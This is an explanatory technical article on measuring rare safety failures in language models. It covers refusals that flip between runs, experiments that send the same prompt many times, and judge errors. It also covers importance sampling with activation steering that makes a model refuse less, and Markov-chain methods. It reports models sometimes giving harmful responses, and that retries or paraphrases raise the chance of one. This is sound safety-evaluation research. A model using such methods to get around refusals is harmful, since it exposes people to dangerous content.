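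Rounding can directly change which token is chosen only when the top logits are nearly tied. Sampling occasionally picks a token whose logit is 7 below the highest, but a rounding error of 0.1 in each logit cannot close that gap, so rounding alone will not put "soup" in place of "garage". It could, however, reverse a near-tie between "Sure" and the first word of a refusal. The failure probability at temperature zero would then be strictly between 0 and 1, and it would depend on the server's traffic as well as on the model.

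Batching can change a model's output through filler tokens as well as through rounding. Servers often add these tokens so that all the texts in a batch have the same length. In the GPT-2 classifiers that Kasa and colleagues tested, the filler came first and moved the real tokens to later positions, which the model treats as a different input. Changing the amount of filler changed 20% of labels, including some with wide margins. It changed no labels in tests of Qwen3 and ModernBERT, two newer models that use the distance between tokens instead of their absolute positions.

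Another exception arises when a server saves memory by storing numbers as 8-bit integers. If it sets the scale for those integers from the whole batch, the content of other people's texts affects how it rounds the numbers for yours. In a batch of 256, swapping the other texts changed 3.7% of the GPT-2 classifier's labels.

### What reproducibility is worth

Rounding also prevents exact replay at higher temperatures. A fixed seed reproduces the sampling noise, but the software draws the same tokens only if the probabilities are also the same. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured token probabilities on several kinds of GPU and with several batch sizes, and found that numerical variation can significantly affect text sampled at temperatures above zero. Probabilities near 0 or 1 varied least, as the softmax formula predicts. Raising a token's logit by 0.1 increases a probability of 50% to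 52.5%, but increases a probability of 1 in a million to only 1.1 in a million. Rounding errors of this size hardly affect how often a rare token appears, but they can stop an engineer from reproducing a particular response that contains it.

With batch-invariant kernels and a saved seed, an engineer can reproduce a failed response exactly. The methods described earlier for rerunning a response with the same noise require this. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out that many everyday procedures assume that greedy decoding is reproducible, including benchmark tests, regression tests (which check whether an update has changed a system's behaviour) and using one model to grade another.

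There are other ways to reduce the variation. That paper investigates further training that widens a model's margins, so that fewer choices are near-ties. Kasa and colleagues recomputed only a classifier's least certain predictions, using fp32 and a batch size of one. In a test on 1,274 texts, recomputing 22% of the predictions caught all 44 labels that had changed. They also measured batch-invariant kernels, which barely slowed inference at a batch size of one but made large batches 1.3 to 1.5 times slower.

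Greedy decoding guarantees the same answer only when the prompt is identical, and users rarely phrase a question in exactly the same way. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 51% after one wording and 49% after another. Greedy decoding answers "yes" to the first and "no" to the second every time, although the model's probabilities are almost the same. Similarly, if a harmful token has the largest logit after one wording in 10,000, people who use that wording will get that token on every attempt.

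De Mijolla, Saddiq and Moore (2025) point out in *Waste Not, Want Not* that a fixed seed doesn't solve this problem either. They propose using the same Gumbel noise for different prompts. In the yes-or-no example, two answers would agree 98% of the time with shared noise, compared with half the time with separate noise. Similar responses often use the same word at different positions, so their method also carries most of the noise forward from one position to the next, with an adjustment that keeps the draws independent within a response.

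De Mijolla and colleagues tested shared noise by asking four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters 300 questions, each in two wordings. Shared noise made the two responses more similar at every temperature above zero. Matching that improvement with ordinary sampling would have required roughly halving the temperature. But greedy decoding produced the most similar responses, so the yes-or-no example is not typical of whole responses. They still recommend against relying on greedy decoding in general, because it has a reputation for producing lower-quality text.

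### The dispute over deterministic inference

Thinking Machines Lab regards the variation as a fault that engineers should fix. Its article criticises the attitude that a little more randomness does no harm in a system that is already probabilistic, since small unexplained differences may be signs of a real bug. (A later section describes one such bug, a compiler fault that sometimes dropped the most probable token.)

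The lab's other main argument concerns reinforcement learning, where a model trains on its own responses. The program that generates the responses and the one that trains on them usually compute slightly different probabilities, so the model in effect learns from the responses of a slightly different model. In an experiment with maths problems, the reward collapsed partway through training when nothing corrected for this mismatch. Training went smoothly when the two programs' probabilities matched exactly, and also when a standard correction reweighted the responses.

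Joshi and colleagues take the opposite view, writing that "deterministic inference kills" a model's ability to express uncertainty and explore different lines of reasoning. They argue that a language model defines a probability distribution over responses, and that a single fixed response hides nearly all of it. They distinguish three goals: identical output on every run, stable frequencies of different outcomes, and stable meaning. In their view, most applications need stable frequencies and stable meaning, and identical output can mislead testers about the frequencies. If the greedy response to a dangerous request is a refusal, a greedy test detects no risk, whether the failure probability under sampling is zero or 10%.

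That argument is sound, but their experiments support it less than they seem to. On reworded questions, Claude kept 85% to 91% of its original accuracy with sampling and 79% to 82% with greedy decoding. But the sampled result was a majority vote over ten responses, which a user who receives one response does not get. The safety comparison also sets one greedy response against eight sampled ones. For Llama-3.1-8B, greedy decoding gave a harmful response to 6% of attack prompts, while at least one of eight samples was harmful for 32%. The caption to these figures describes the pattern as occurring "in our simulations", so they are weak evidence about real models.

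The two sides also mean different things by deterministic inference. Joshi and colleagues compare greedy decoding with sampling, whereas the lab's kernels remove rounding differences and work at any temperature. *Stochastic CHAOS* includes no experiments comparing batch-invariant kernels with ordinary ones, and nothing in it suggests that rounding differences are useful in themselves. Rounding differences are a poor way to explore a model's distribution because they change the order of tokens only when their probabilities are nearly equal, and how often they do so depends on server load.

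Joshi and colleagues accept that exact reproducibility is essential for regression testing, investigating past incidents and some kinds of reinforcement learning, but they object to making it the default for deployment and evaluation. Testers can get both reproducibility and an estimate of the failure probability by sampling 1,000 responses at T = 1 on batch-invariant kernels and recording the seed of each. The share of responses that fail gives the estimate, and testers can replay any response exactly from its seed.

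## Experiments that repeat the same prompt

The most direct way to measure a failure probability is to send one prompt many times and count the failures. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) did this for 313 requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of requests that a safe model should refuse. It used the plain requests, without jailbreaks (wording designed to get around a model's safety training). Five open models answered every request once under greedy decoding and 10,000 times at T = 1, or about three million sampled responses per model. A small model trained as a judge scored each response from 0 to 1, and responses that scored 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

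The table shows the share of requests that drew at least one harmful response:

| Model | Greedy, one response | T = 1, 10,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

In one example, Llama-3.1-8B refused a request outright in one response. In another response to the same request, it warned that the activity was illegal and then began to list the steps.

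A request counts in the right-hand column if even one of its 10,000 responses is harmful. A request with a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 therefore has a 63% chance of being included, yet a person who sends it once will almost certainly get a refusal. The two columns differ in both temperature and number of responses, so the table can't show how much of the increase comes from each. Angell and colleagues tested only single requests to models that do not reason before answering.

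### Why the ranking of models can reverse

With few responses per request, Llama-3.1-8B answered fewer requests harmfully than Qwen2.5-7B did. After 1,000 responses per request the order had changed, and after 10,000 Llama was ten percentage points worse. This can happen because the expected share of prompts with at least one failure in k responses is

`share(k) = average over prompts x of [1 - (1 - q(x))^k]`

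where q(x) is the failure probability of prompt x. At k = 1 this is simply the average failure probability. As k grows, it approaches the share of prompts whose failure probability is above zero, however small.

In a hypothetical example, model A fails 1% of the time on 20% of requests and never on the rest. Model B fails 0.05% of the time on 70% of requests and never on the rest.

| Responses per request | 1 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
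|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.2% | 12.7% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Model B | 0.035% | 3.4% | 27.5% | 69.5% |

Model B looks far worse at 10,000 responses, but model A produces almost six times as many harmful responses if each request is sent only once. The ranking at k = 1 is therefore the relevant one unless a service lets one person retry thousands of times, in which case the ranking at large k matters.

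### Refusals that change between runs

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, used more prompts and far fewer responses to each. Four open models answered 876 harmful requests from two standard benchmarks, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled every response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Larsen says that a prompt flips if its responses do not all get the same label. The share of prompts that flipped across the five seeds was:

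| Temperature | Average | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.8% | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 13.9% | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 16.8% | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 19.4% | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

One cause of the flips at T = 0 is the rounding described in the previous section. They can't come from drawing less likely tokens, because greedy decoding always picks the most likely one. All five greedy responses were identical for 73.4% of prompts with Llama, but for only 17.6% with Qwen2.5.

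The other cause is the judge, which ran at its default temperature of 1 and sometimes gave different labels to the same text. Among the 154 prompts for which Qwen2.5 produced five identical responses, the judge gave mixed labels on nine. If that rate held for all 876 prompts, the judge alone would produce about 51 flips, compared with the 81 Larsen counted for this model at T = 0. For Llama, the judge gave mixed labels on only one prompt out of 643.

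A flip also does not require a harmful response, since a change from a refusal to a partial answer counts as a flip. Over all 20 responses to each prompt, 24.9% of prompts flipped. That falls to 17.8% if partial answers count as compliance, and to 11.4% if they count as refusals. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, and those about self-harm were the most stable.

Full compliance was least common at T = 1, at 3.0% of responses. Larsen suggests that some responses at that temperature were too incoherent to help anyone. Higher temperatures made the models less consistent in these tests but did not make them comply more often on average.

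Larsen also found that, for Llama-3.1-8B, one randomly chosen response disagreed with the majority label of all 20 responses for about 7.6% of prompts. The rate fell to 4.9% with three responses and 2.2% with ten. Larsen therefore recommends at least three responses per prompt.

That advice suits a tester who wants to know what the model usually does, but the majority label is the wrong standard for a rare failure. If a model complies with a request 10% of the time, the majority of 20 responses will almost certainly be refusals. A test of three responses will produce only refusals 73% of the time, and Larsen's measure counts such a test as correct even though it missed the problem.

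A similar limit applies to Larsen's estimate of how many attempts an attacker needs. The median was two attempts, but it was calculated only from the 454 combinations of prompt and model that produced at least one compliant response in 20. This excludes most combinations with a failure probability of 1 in 1,000.

### Failure rates and temperature

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) adapts a method from electronics, where engineers stress components to make faults appear sooner. For language models, the stress is a higher temperature and many repetitions. In an initial calibration test, Gemma-3N-E4B, a small Google model, failed in 5.5% of responses at T = 0, 6.8% at T = 0.7 and 7.6% at T = 1. Broadwater's *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) describes the same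 test and gives the same figures, so the two papers should be counted as one result.

Again, sampling a token other than the most likely one cannot explain the failures at T = 0. Going from T = 1 to greedy decoding removed a little over a quarter of this model's failures. To explain the rest, the tester would have to look at the prompt or the model's training. The difference between the two rates is a net effect, since sampling can also turn a bad greedy response into a refusal.

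The increase did not recur in Broadwater's main experiment, which tested four models on 90 prompts from 18 risk categories at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 0.8. The failure rates of GPT-4o, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma barely changed with temperature. The failure rate of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, fell as temperature rose, from about 8% at T = 0 to 3% at T = 0.8.

Broadwater's broad definition of failure helps to explain this. It covers harmful content, nonsense, and any reply to a harmful request that lacks an explicit refusal, even if the reply is harmless. At T = 0 the labels were:

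| Model | Harmful | No explicit refusal | Nonsense | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.3% | 0.5% | 6.1% | 92.2% |
| Gemma-3N-E4B | 5.4% | 14.1% | 0.0% | 80.5% |

Most of GPT-OSS-20B's failures under greedy decoding (T = 0) were nonsense, and its total for all failures at T = 0.8 was lower than the total for nonsense alone at T = 0. The comparison between the models also depends heavily on the definition of failure. Gemma failed 2.5 times as often as GPT-OSS-20B by the broad definition, 4.3 times as often counting only harmful content, and 11 times as often counting harmful content and missing refusals but not nonsense.

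Broadwater contrasts these rates with a conventional test of three responses per prompt, in which Gemma scored 0.978 out of 1, and concludes that small tests hide risk. The number of responses cannot explain the contrast, because an average over three responses per prompt has the same expected value as an average over 100. Under Broadwater's scoring rule, the label rates above would give Gemma about 0.88, so something else must have differed between the two tests, probably the scoring. A small test does miss some prompts that fail occasionally, and in all four models the share of prompts with no observed failure fell when Broadwater took more responses.

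*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller experiment in which a model gave harmful responses despite truncation. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, an older Meta model, at T = 0.8 with top-k at 40 and top-p at 0.9. When the model answered each request once, none of three automatic judges found a harmful response. When it answered each request 100 times, a manual review found at least one harmful response for about 42% of requests. With top-p at 0.9, the model could choose a token other than the most likely one only where the most likely token had less than 90% of the probability.

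### What a clean test shows

If a prompt has failure probability q, the chance that n independent responses all pass is (1 - q)^n. For q = 0.001, a tester who runs the prompt 100 times has about a 90% chance (0.999^100) of seeing no failures.

A clean test still sets a limit on how common the failure can be. To find it, set the chance of n passes to 5% and solve for q:

`q = 1 - 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n`

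The approximation works for large n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to -3. The bound is called a 95% upper confidence limit because, if the true failure probability were higher, n clean responses would occur less than 5% of the time.

| Clean responses | Upper limit on q | Failures per million responses at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 950,000 |
| 3 | 63% | 632,000 |
| 10 | 26% | 259,000 |
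| 100 | 3.0% | 29,500 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |

Broadwater tested each combination of prompt and model with three responses, and 81.7% of the combinations showed no failure. A prompt that fails 20% of the time would pass such a test about half the time.

Broadwater also found that estimated failure rates level off after 20 to 50 responses per prompt, and suggests that testers could stop when the estimate stabilises. This advice is risky for rare failures because an estimate that stays at zero also looks stable. At a failure probability of 1 in 1,000, 50 responses contain no failures 95% of the time.

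Observing a few failures still leaves wide uncertainty about the failure rate. Ten failures in 10,000 responses give an estimated rate of 1 in 1,000, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 18 per 10,000. Angell and colleagues use this example but misprint the upper limit as 1.8 per 10,000. One failure in 10,000 responses is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. The next section covers methods that estimate such small probabilities with fewer responses.

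### Risk over many responses

The same formula describes deployment. The expected number of failures in n responses is n × q, and the chance of at least one is

`P(at least one) = 1 - (1 - q)^n ≈ 1 - exp(-n × q)`

If each response has a one-in-a-million chance of failure, a million responses will produce one failure on average, with a 63% chance of at least one. A footnote in Angell and colleagues equates that chance with n × q, the number of responses times the failure probability, which would make it 1. This approximation is accurate only when n × q is much smaller than 1. The service would have to give three million responses for a 95% chance of at least one failure.

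In real traffic q differs from prompt to prompt, so the expected number of failures depends on what users send. Suppose that one request in 10,000 is harmful and that the model answers one in 1,000 of those harmfully. The overall rate is then one in ten million, or 100 harmful responses a day for a service that receives a billion requests a day. A benchmark of only harmful requests measures the one-in-1,000 rate but not how often users send such requests.

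The 63% figure also holds only if failures are independent. They might instead come in batches of ten, for example if a faulty server affects many conversations at once. A million responses would then still contain one failure on average, but the chance of at least one would be only about 10%. A tester who samples on a day without the fault would see none of these failures.

### More prompts or more responses per prompt

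A tester with a fixed budget has to choose between trying many prompts and repeating each one. Suppose that 1% of prompts have a failure probability of 10% and that the rest never fail. Here are four ways to spend 10,000 responses:

| Prompts × responses | Faulty prompts in the test (expected) | Faulty prompts found (expected) | Chance of seeing no failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 × 1 | 100 | 10 | 0.005% |
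| 1,000 × 10 | 10 | 6.5 | 0.1% |
| 100 × 100 | 1 | 1 | 37% |
| 10 × 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 90% |

Each design produces ten failures on average. With few prompts, though, they come all together or not at all. If the aim is to estimate the average failure rate, the variance of the estimate with m prompts and k responses to each is

`variance = (V + W/k) / m`

Here V is the variance of q between prompts and W is the average of q × (1 - q), which measures the randomness of individual responses. For a fixed total of m × k responses, the variance of the estimate is smallest at k = 1.

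New prompts are rarely free, because someone has to write and check them. If a new prompt costs as much as c responses, the best number of responses per prompt is

`k = sqrt(c × W / V)`

In the example, W is about nine times V, so if a prompt costs as much as 100 responses, it is worth sampling about 30 responses per prompt.

These results concern the average over prompts. To find out whether a model refuses a particular prompt consistently, a tester has to repeat that prompt. A tester with one response per prompt also can't tell whether ten failures came from ten prompts that always fail or from a hundred that fail a tenth of the time. Rerunning only the prompts that failed would distinguish these cases with few extra responses, as long as the tester leaves the reruns out of the average, which they would bias upwards.

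Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request can make a harmful response much more likely. For each of 100 requests, they collected 100 responses to the original wording and 100 to the most dangerous of 25 paraphrases. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful response to 11% of the original requests and 61% of the paraphrases. The comparison favours paraphrasing because they had already used many responses to find the most dangerous paraphrase.

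### When the judge is wrong

All these counts depend on a judge, and its mistakes matter more as failures become rarer. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, met this problem at Pinterest, where a language model labels samples of what users see. Let r be the judge's recall, the share of real failures it flags, and f its false-positive rate, the share of harmless items it flags. The rate it reports is then

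`measured rate = r × q + f × (1 - q)`

With a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of just 0.1%, this gives:

| True failure rate | Measured rate | Share of flagged items that are harmless |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 0.19% | 53% |
| 0.01% | 0.11% | 92% |
| 0.001% | 0.10% | 99% |

Below a true failure rate of 0.1%, the measured rate mainly reflects the judge's errors. If a developer reduced the true rate from 0.1% to 0.001%, the measured rate would fall by only about half.

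If a request counts as a success once any of its responses is flagged, every extra response adds another chance for a false alarm. Nguyen and colleagues collected 100 responses per request, and the share of requests with at least one success was 100%, 80% or 50%, depending on the judge. The 100% came from a program that only looked for refusal phrases, so it counted incoherent responses as successes. The 50% came from a language model that also rated how specific and convincing each response was. This was the closest to the 42% from the manual review, which was informal and subjective.

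False positives from the judge could distort the 10,000-response experiment even more. If Llama-3.1-8B had never produced a harmful response but the judge had wrongly flagged 1.35 of every 10,000 responses, about 74% of requests would still have had at least one flagged response, which is the figure that Angell and colleagues report. For Olmo-3-7B, only 17.9% of requests had a flagged response, which implies at most about 2 false positives per 100,000 responses if they were evenly spread. However, the judge's accuracy on one model's refusals may not carry over to another's. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes but report no human check of the flagged responses, so the 74% is less certain than the sample size suggests.

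Rearranging the formula gives a correction, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

`q = (measured rate - f) / (r - f)`

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the correction to language-model judges and adds a confidence interval. The variance of the corrected estimate grows as 1/(r - f)^2, a result from epidemiology that *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cites. If r - f is 0.2, the standard error is five times what it would be with a perfect judge.

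For rare failures, the harder problem is measuring f. If people check 1,000 harmless responses and the judge has flagged none of them, f could still be as high as 0.3% by the 3/n rule, which is three times a true failure rate of 0.1%. It usually takes less work to have people read everything the judge flags, which is 19 responses out of 10,000 in the second row of the table.

Reading the flagged responses doesn't catch failures that the judge misses, and two judges can disagree a great deal about which responses are failures. Larsen had both Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B label about 35,000 responses, and they agreed on 89% of them. Haiku labeled 2,915 responses as full compliance and Llama labeled 1,955, with 1,417 in common.

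*Catching One in Five* (2026), which studies judges for systems that carry out transactions, reports a recall of about 20% for types of failure. If a judge with that recall for individual responses flags nothing in 1,000 of them, the upper limit on the failure probability is 3/(0.2 × 1,000), or 1.5%, instead of the 0.3% it would be with perfect recall. If nobody has measured the judge's recall, a rate of zero sets no limit at all, as the paper points out. Measuring recall requires a collection of real failures, which is hard to assemble for a model that rarely fails.

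## Estimating failure probabilities too small to observe directly

Counting failures gets more expensive as they get rarer. If a prompt has failure probability q, an estimate from n responses has a relative standard error of

`relative error = sqrt((1 - q) / (n × q))`

If a prompt has a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, a tester who samples 10,000 responses to it expects one failure, and the estimated probability has a relative error of about 100%. Reducing the error to 10% requires about 100 failures, or a million responses. If the failure probability is one in a million, the same 10% error requires 100 million responses.

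### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws responses from a different distribution, in which failures are common, and then corrects for having done so. Let h(y) be 1 if response y is a failure and 0 if it isn't, and let A(y | x) be the probability that an altered model gives that response. Multiplying and dividing each term of the failure probability by A(y | x) changes nothing:

`q(x) = sum over y of P(y | x) × h(y) = sum over y of A(y | x) × w(y) × h(y)`

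where w(y) = P(y | x) / A(y | x) is the weight of the response. The right-hand side is the average of w × h over responses from the altered model, so a tester can estimate it from n such responses:

`estimate = (1/n) × sum over i of w(y_i) × h(y_i)`

To find a weight, the tester runs the response through both models and divides one product of token probabilities by the other.

Suppose (with invented numbers) that a model fails whenever its reply to a dangerous request begins with "Sure", and never otherwise:

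| Reply begins with | Original model | Altered model | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.01% | 20% | 0.0005 |
| Anything else | 99.99% | 80% | 1.25 |

In 500 draws from the altered model, about 100 are failures, each with a weight of 0.0005. The estimate is 100 × 0.0005 / 500, or 0.0001, which is the original model's failure probability. The relative error is about 9%. Plain sampling would need 1.25 million responses to be as precise.

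### How a few huge weights can ruin the estimate

The example works well because every failure has the same small weight. Suppose the model can also fail in a second way, by starting with a refusal and then giving the instructions anyway. The original model does this 0.01% of the time and the altered model only 0.001% of the time, so these failures have a weight of 10. The true failure probability is now 0.0002.

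In 99.5% of tests, the 500 draws include no failure of the second kind, and the estimate is about 0.0001, half the true value. In the other 0.5%, a single failure of that kind, with a weight of 10, adds 10/500 to the estimate, which becomes about 0.02, a hundred times too high. The estimator is unbiased, since these results average out to 0.0002, but almost every tester will get an estimate that is too low and be unable to tell from the 500 responses. If the altered model can't produce the second kind of failure, for example because a truncation rule excludes one of its tokens, the estimate stays too low however many responses the tester draws.

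Long responses make this worse because a response's weight is a product over all its tokens. Suppose a tester used the simplest alteration, a higher temperature, and sampled 200-token responses at T = 1.3 to learn about T = 1, with the six candidates from the parking example at each position. The weights would average 1, as they do for any altered model that can produce every response. But a typical weight would be about 0.025, and two-thirds of the weights would fall between 0.0014 and 0.45. The average would therefore depend on a few rare responses with very large weights.

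### An altered model that refuses less

Angell and colleagues, whose brute-force counts appear in the previous section, designed their method to keep the weights under control. It has four steps:

1. **Alter the model.** They adjust the model's internal activations while it runs, so that it refuses less often. This technique, called activation steering, needs no training and has an adjustable strength. A stronger adjustment produces more harmful responses, but they resemble the original model's harmful responses less.
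2. **Mix it with the original.** At each token, they average the probabilities from the two models, giving the original a share α. Every token then keeps at least α times its original probability, so no token can multiply the weight by more than 1/α.
3. **Switch back.** After a set number of tokens, the original model writes the rest. Both models then give the remaining tokens the same probability, which cancels out of the weight.
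4. **Choose the settings.** The strength, the share α and the switching point are chosen together by the cross-entropy method.

Steps 2 and 3 work best together. With α = 0.5, each token can at most double the weight. Over 200 tokens, the limit would be about 10^60, which is too high to be useful, but if sampling switches to the original model after ten tokens, the limit is 1,024.

The cross-entropy method starts from the ideal altered model, which would produce only failures, in the same proportions as the original model does. Every weight would then equal q(x), and a single draw would give the exact answer. Nobody can build this model without already knowing the failures, but testers can look for the settings that come closest to it. Angell and colleagues sample responses under randomly chosen settings, have a judge mark the failures, and compute for each candidate setting s

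`loss(s) = -(1/n) × sum over i of w(y_i) × h(y_i) × ln A_s(y_i | x)`

The loss is low if setting s gives a high probability to the failures that the original model is most likely to produce. Computing it takes one pass through each response and no new sampling. The researchers used a tenth of the requests to choose one setting for each model, then applied it to all of them. For every model tested, the chosen setting had a smaller error than the other steering strengths they tried.

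### How well the estimates agree with counting

With 1,000 draws per request, most estimates were close to the brute-force estimates from 10,000 responses. Angell and colleagues report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute force, and that 500 draws are enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. Computing time falls by a smaller factor, because each draw from a mixture requires running both models until the switch.

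The comparison is most informative for failure probabilities above about 1 in 1,000, where the brute-force count includes at least ten failures. It excludes requests for which brute force found no failure, which distorts the results for the rarest failures. A request with a true failure probability of 1 in 100,000 is included only if brute force happened to find a failure, and the brute-force estimate is then at least ten times too high.

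Some of the estimated probabilities are far too small to measure by counting failures, such as 5 in a trillion for one request to Phi-4. An estimate like this could be much too low if the altered model rarely produces the original model's main kind of failure.

Angell and colleagues also tested two problems that arise with harmless questions, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making up facts). For each problem, they put 20 leading questions to Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. One question asked about the mating habits of the Pacific Tree Octopus, which does not exist. Llama generated one response stating that it could find no information and another giving a scientific name and a habitat. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored each response for coherence and for the problem being tested, and a response counted only if both scores were at least 50 out of 100. Importance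 sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for sycophancy, which was rarer.

The judge's mistakes can distort this estimate more than they would a simple count. In the "Sure" example, an ordinary refusal has a weight of 1.25. If the judge wrongly flags one refusal among the 500 responses, that error adds 1.25/500, or 0.0025, and the estimate becomes 26 times too high. Such errors are easy to find, because a tester can start by reading the flagged responses with the largest weights.

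Steering requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use this method on most commercial models. Angell and colleagues suggest that future versions might need only the ability to supply the start of a response and read the token probabilities. They also give formulas for extending the method to conversations and reasoning models. A conversation's weight is the product of the ratios for all the model's turns, and a simulated user writes the user's turns.

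For a reasoning model, the weight has to include the reasoning as well as the answer, which could add thousands of tokens and make the weights vary more. Different lines of reasoning can lead to the same answer, so the probability of an answer is an average over all possible lines of reasoning. *Distribution Matching Evolutionary Algorithms for Rare Event Sampling* (2026) approximates this average with a single sampled line. This takes little compute, but the estimate could be far off if the answer depends heavily on which line is sampled.

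### Random prompts and greedy output

In an earlier line of work, the randomness came from the prompt. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, estimated how often a randomly generated prompt would produce a rare output, which was a single token chosen in advance. They used greedy decoding, so a given prompt always produced that token if the token had the largest logit and never did otherwise.

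The researchers used three small models with one, two and four layers, and eight ways of generating prompts, such as random hexadecimal characters or "He screamed:" followed by random capitals and punctuation. To learn the true probabilities, they ran about 4.3 billion random prompts for each combination. They selected 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and limited each estimation method to 65,536 model runs, too few for plain sampling to be useful.

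Two of the methods used importance sampling. The first makes a token more common in the prompts if it tends to raise the target's logit, and treats each position in the prompt separately. The second scores whole prompts, so it can also find combinations of tokens that only work together. It samples prompts in proportion to

`p(prompt) × exp(target logit / T)`

where T controls the strength of the preference, much as temperature does in ordinary sampling. It does this with a random walk that changes one token of the prompt at a time.

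The other two methods used activation extrapolation, which estimates the probability of the rare output without producing it. The simpler one measures the gap between the target's logit and the largest logit on random prompts, and assumes the gap follows a normal distribution. If the target's logit is on average 10 below the largest, with a standard deviation of 2, the gap has to shrink by five standard deviations for the target's logit to become the largest, which happens on about 3 in 10 million prompts. Wu and Hilton used a slightly adjusted version of this formula.

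The second extrapolation method records the model's final internal activations and splits each one into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample. It assumes that the parts are also independent, so that any first part could occur with any second part. A sample of 65,536 activations would give about 4.3 billion combinations, enough to reveal a one-in-a-billion event. The estimate may be wrong if the parts are related in a way that correlation does not capture.

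Wu and Hilton scored each estimate e against the true probability p with the loss

`p/e - ln(p/e) - 1`

which is zero for a perfect estimate, 6.7 for one that is ten times too low and 1.4 for one that is ten times too high. Both importance-sampling methods did better than the two-part method, which did better than the normal distribution. The last was barely better than guessing the same number for every token. Scoring each position separately worked better on smaller models, and scoring whole prompts worked better on larger ones.

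These scores overstate the accuracy of all four methods, because Wu and Hilton first corrected the estimates with a formula they had fitted to tokens with known probabilities. A tester studying a new kind of failure would have no such tokens. The prompts were also random strings, and a developer worried about a single token could block it.

Wu and Hilton still see a case for extrapolation, because importance sampling can't work unless somebody finds an example of the failure. They give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function designed so that nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output. Importance sampling would fail on this model, but treating the output as random gives the right probability immediately. Extrapolation might also offer a new way to train models, by lowering the estimated probability of a failure. Doing the same with importance sampling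 amounts to searching for bad prompts and training on them, which developers already do.

### Markov chains

A Markov chain is a random process in which each state depends only on the one before. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, adapted a method from physics that uses such a chain to move gradually from typical responses towards rare ones. It needs a score that says how close a response is to the rare event. Each step works as follows:

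1. Cut the current response at a random point and let the model write a new ending.
2. If the new version scores at least as high as the old one, keep it.
3. If it scores lower, keep it with probability exp(-b × drop), where b is the strength of the bias, and otherwise return to the old version.

With b = 0.5, for example, a new version that scores four points lower is accepted 13.5% of the time. After many steps, the chain visits each response in proportion to P(y | x) × exp(b × score). The model's own probabilities cancel out of the weights, which depend only on the score and an unknown constant. Dorman and colleagues ran chains at several bias strengths and combined them with ordinary samples. They could work out the constants because the ranges of scores overlapped.

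They tested the method on TinyStories-8M, a model with 8 million parameters that writes children's stories. All the responses continued a single prompt about a rhinoceros for 100 tokens at T = 1. One of their scores was a readability index:

`4.71 × characters per word + 0.5 × words per sentence - 21.43`

A score of 14 corresponds to text for university students, so a high score is a kind of failure for this model. For comparison, direct sampling of about 4 million responses used about as many tokens as the chains but found few or no responses with extreme scores. The chains gave estimates for probabilities that were orders of magnitude smaller.

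Dorman and colleagues consider the estimates for the most extreme scores probably right only to an order of magnitude, because some changed by nearly 100% when they doubled the length of the chains. Successive responses in a chain share most of their text, so a long chain contains much less independent information than its length suggests.

The chains also produced a kind of failure that the score was not meant to measure. Many high-scoring stories contained an absurdly long word, such as a character's name followed by "ru" dozens of times, rather than difficult prose. The model gave these texts a surprisingly high probability, presumably because each further "ru" was easy to predict from the ones before it.

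This method needs no access to the model's weights, as long as the tester can make the model continue a partial response. It does need a score that rises gradually, because a chain can't move toward failures step by step if almost every response scores 0 and a few failures score 1. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) reran the method on yes-or-no events, such as whether a particular token appears, and used the token's probability during the response as the score. One estimate took 128,000 responses, though each step of a chain rewrites only about half of a response. If the failure probability were 1 in 10,000, the same number of ordinary responses would contain about 13 failures, and the estimated probability would have a relative error of 28%. A chain is therefore mainly worth using for rarer events.

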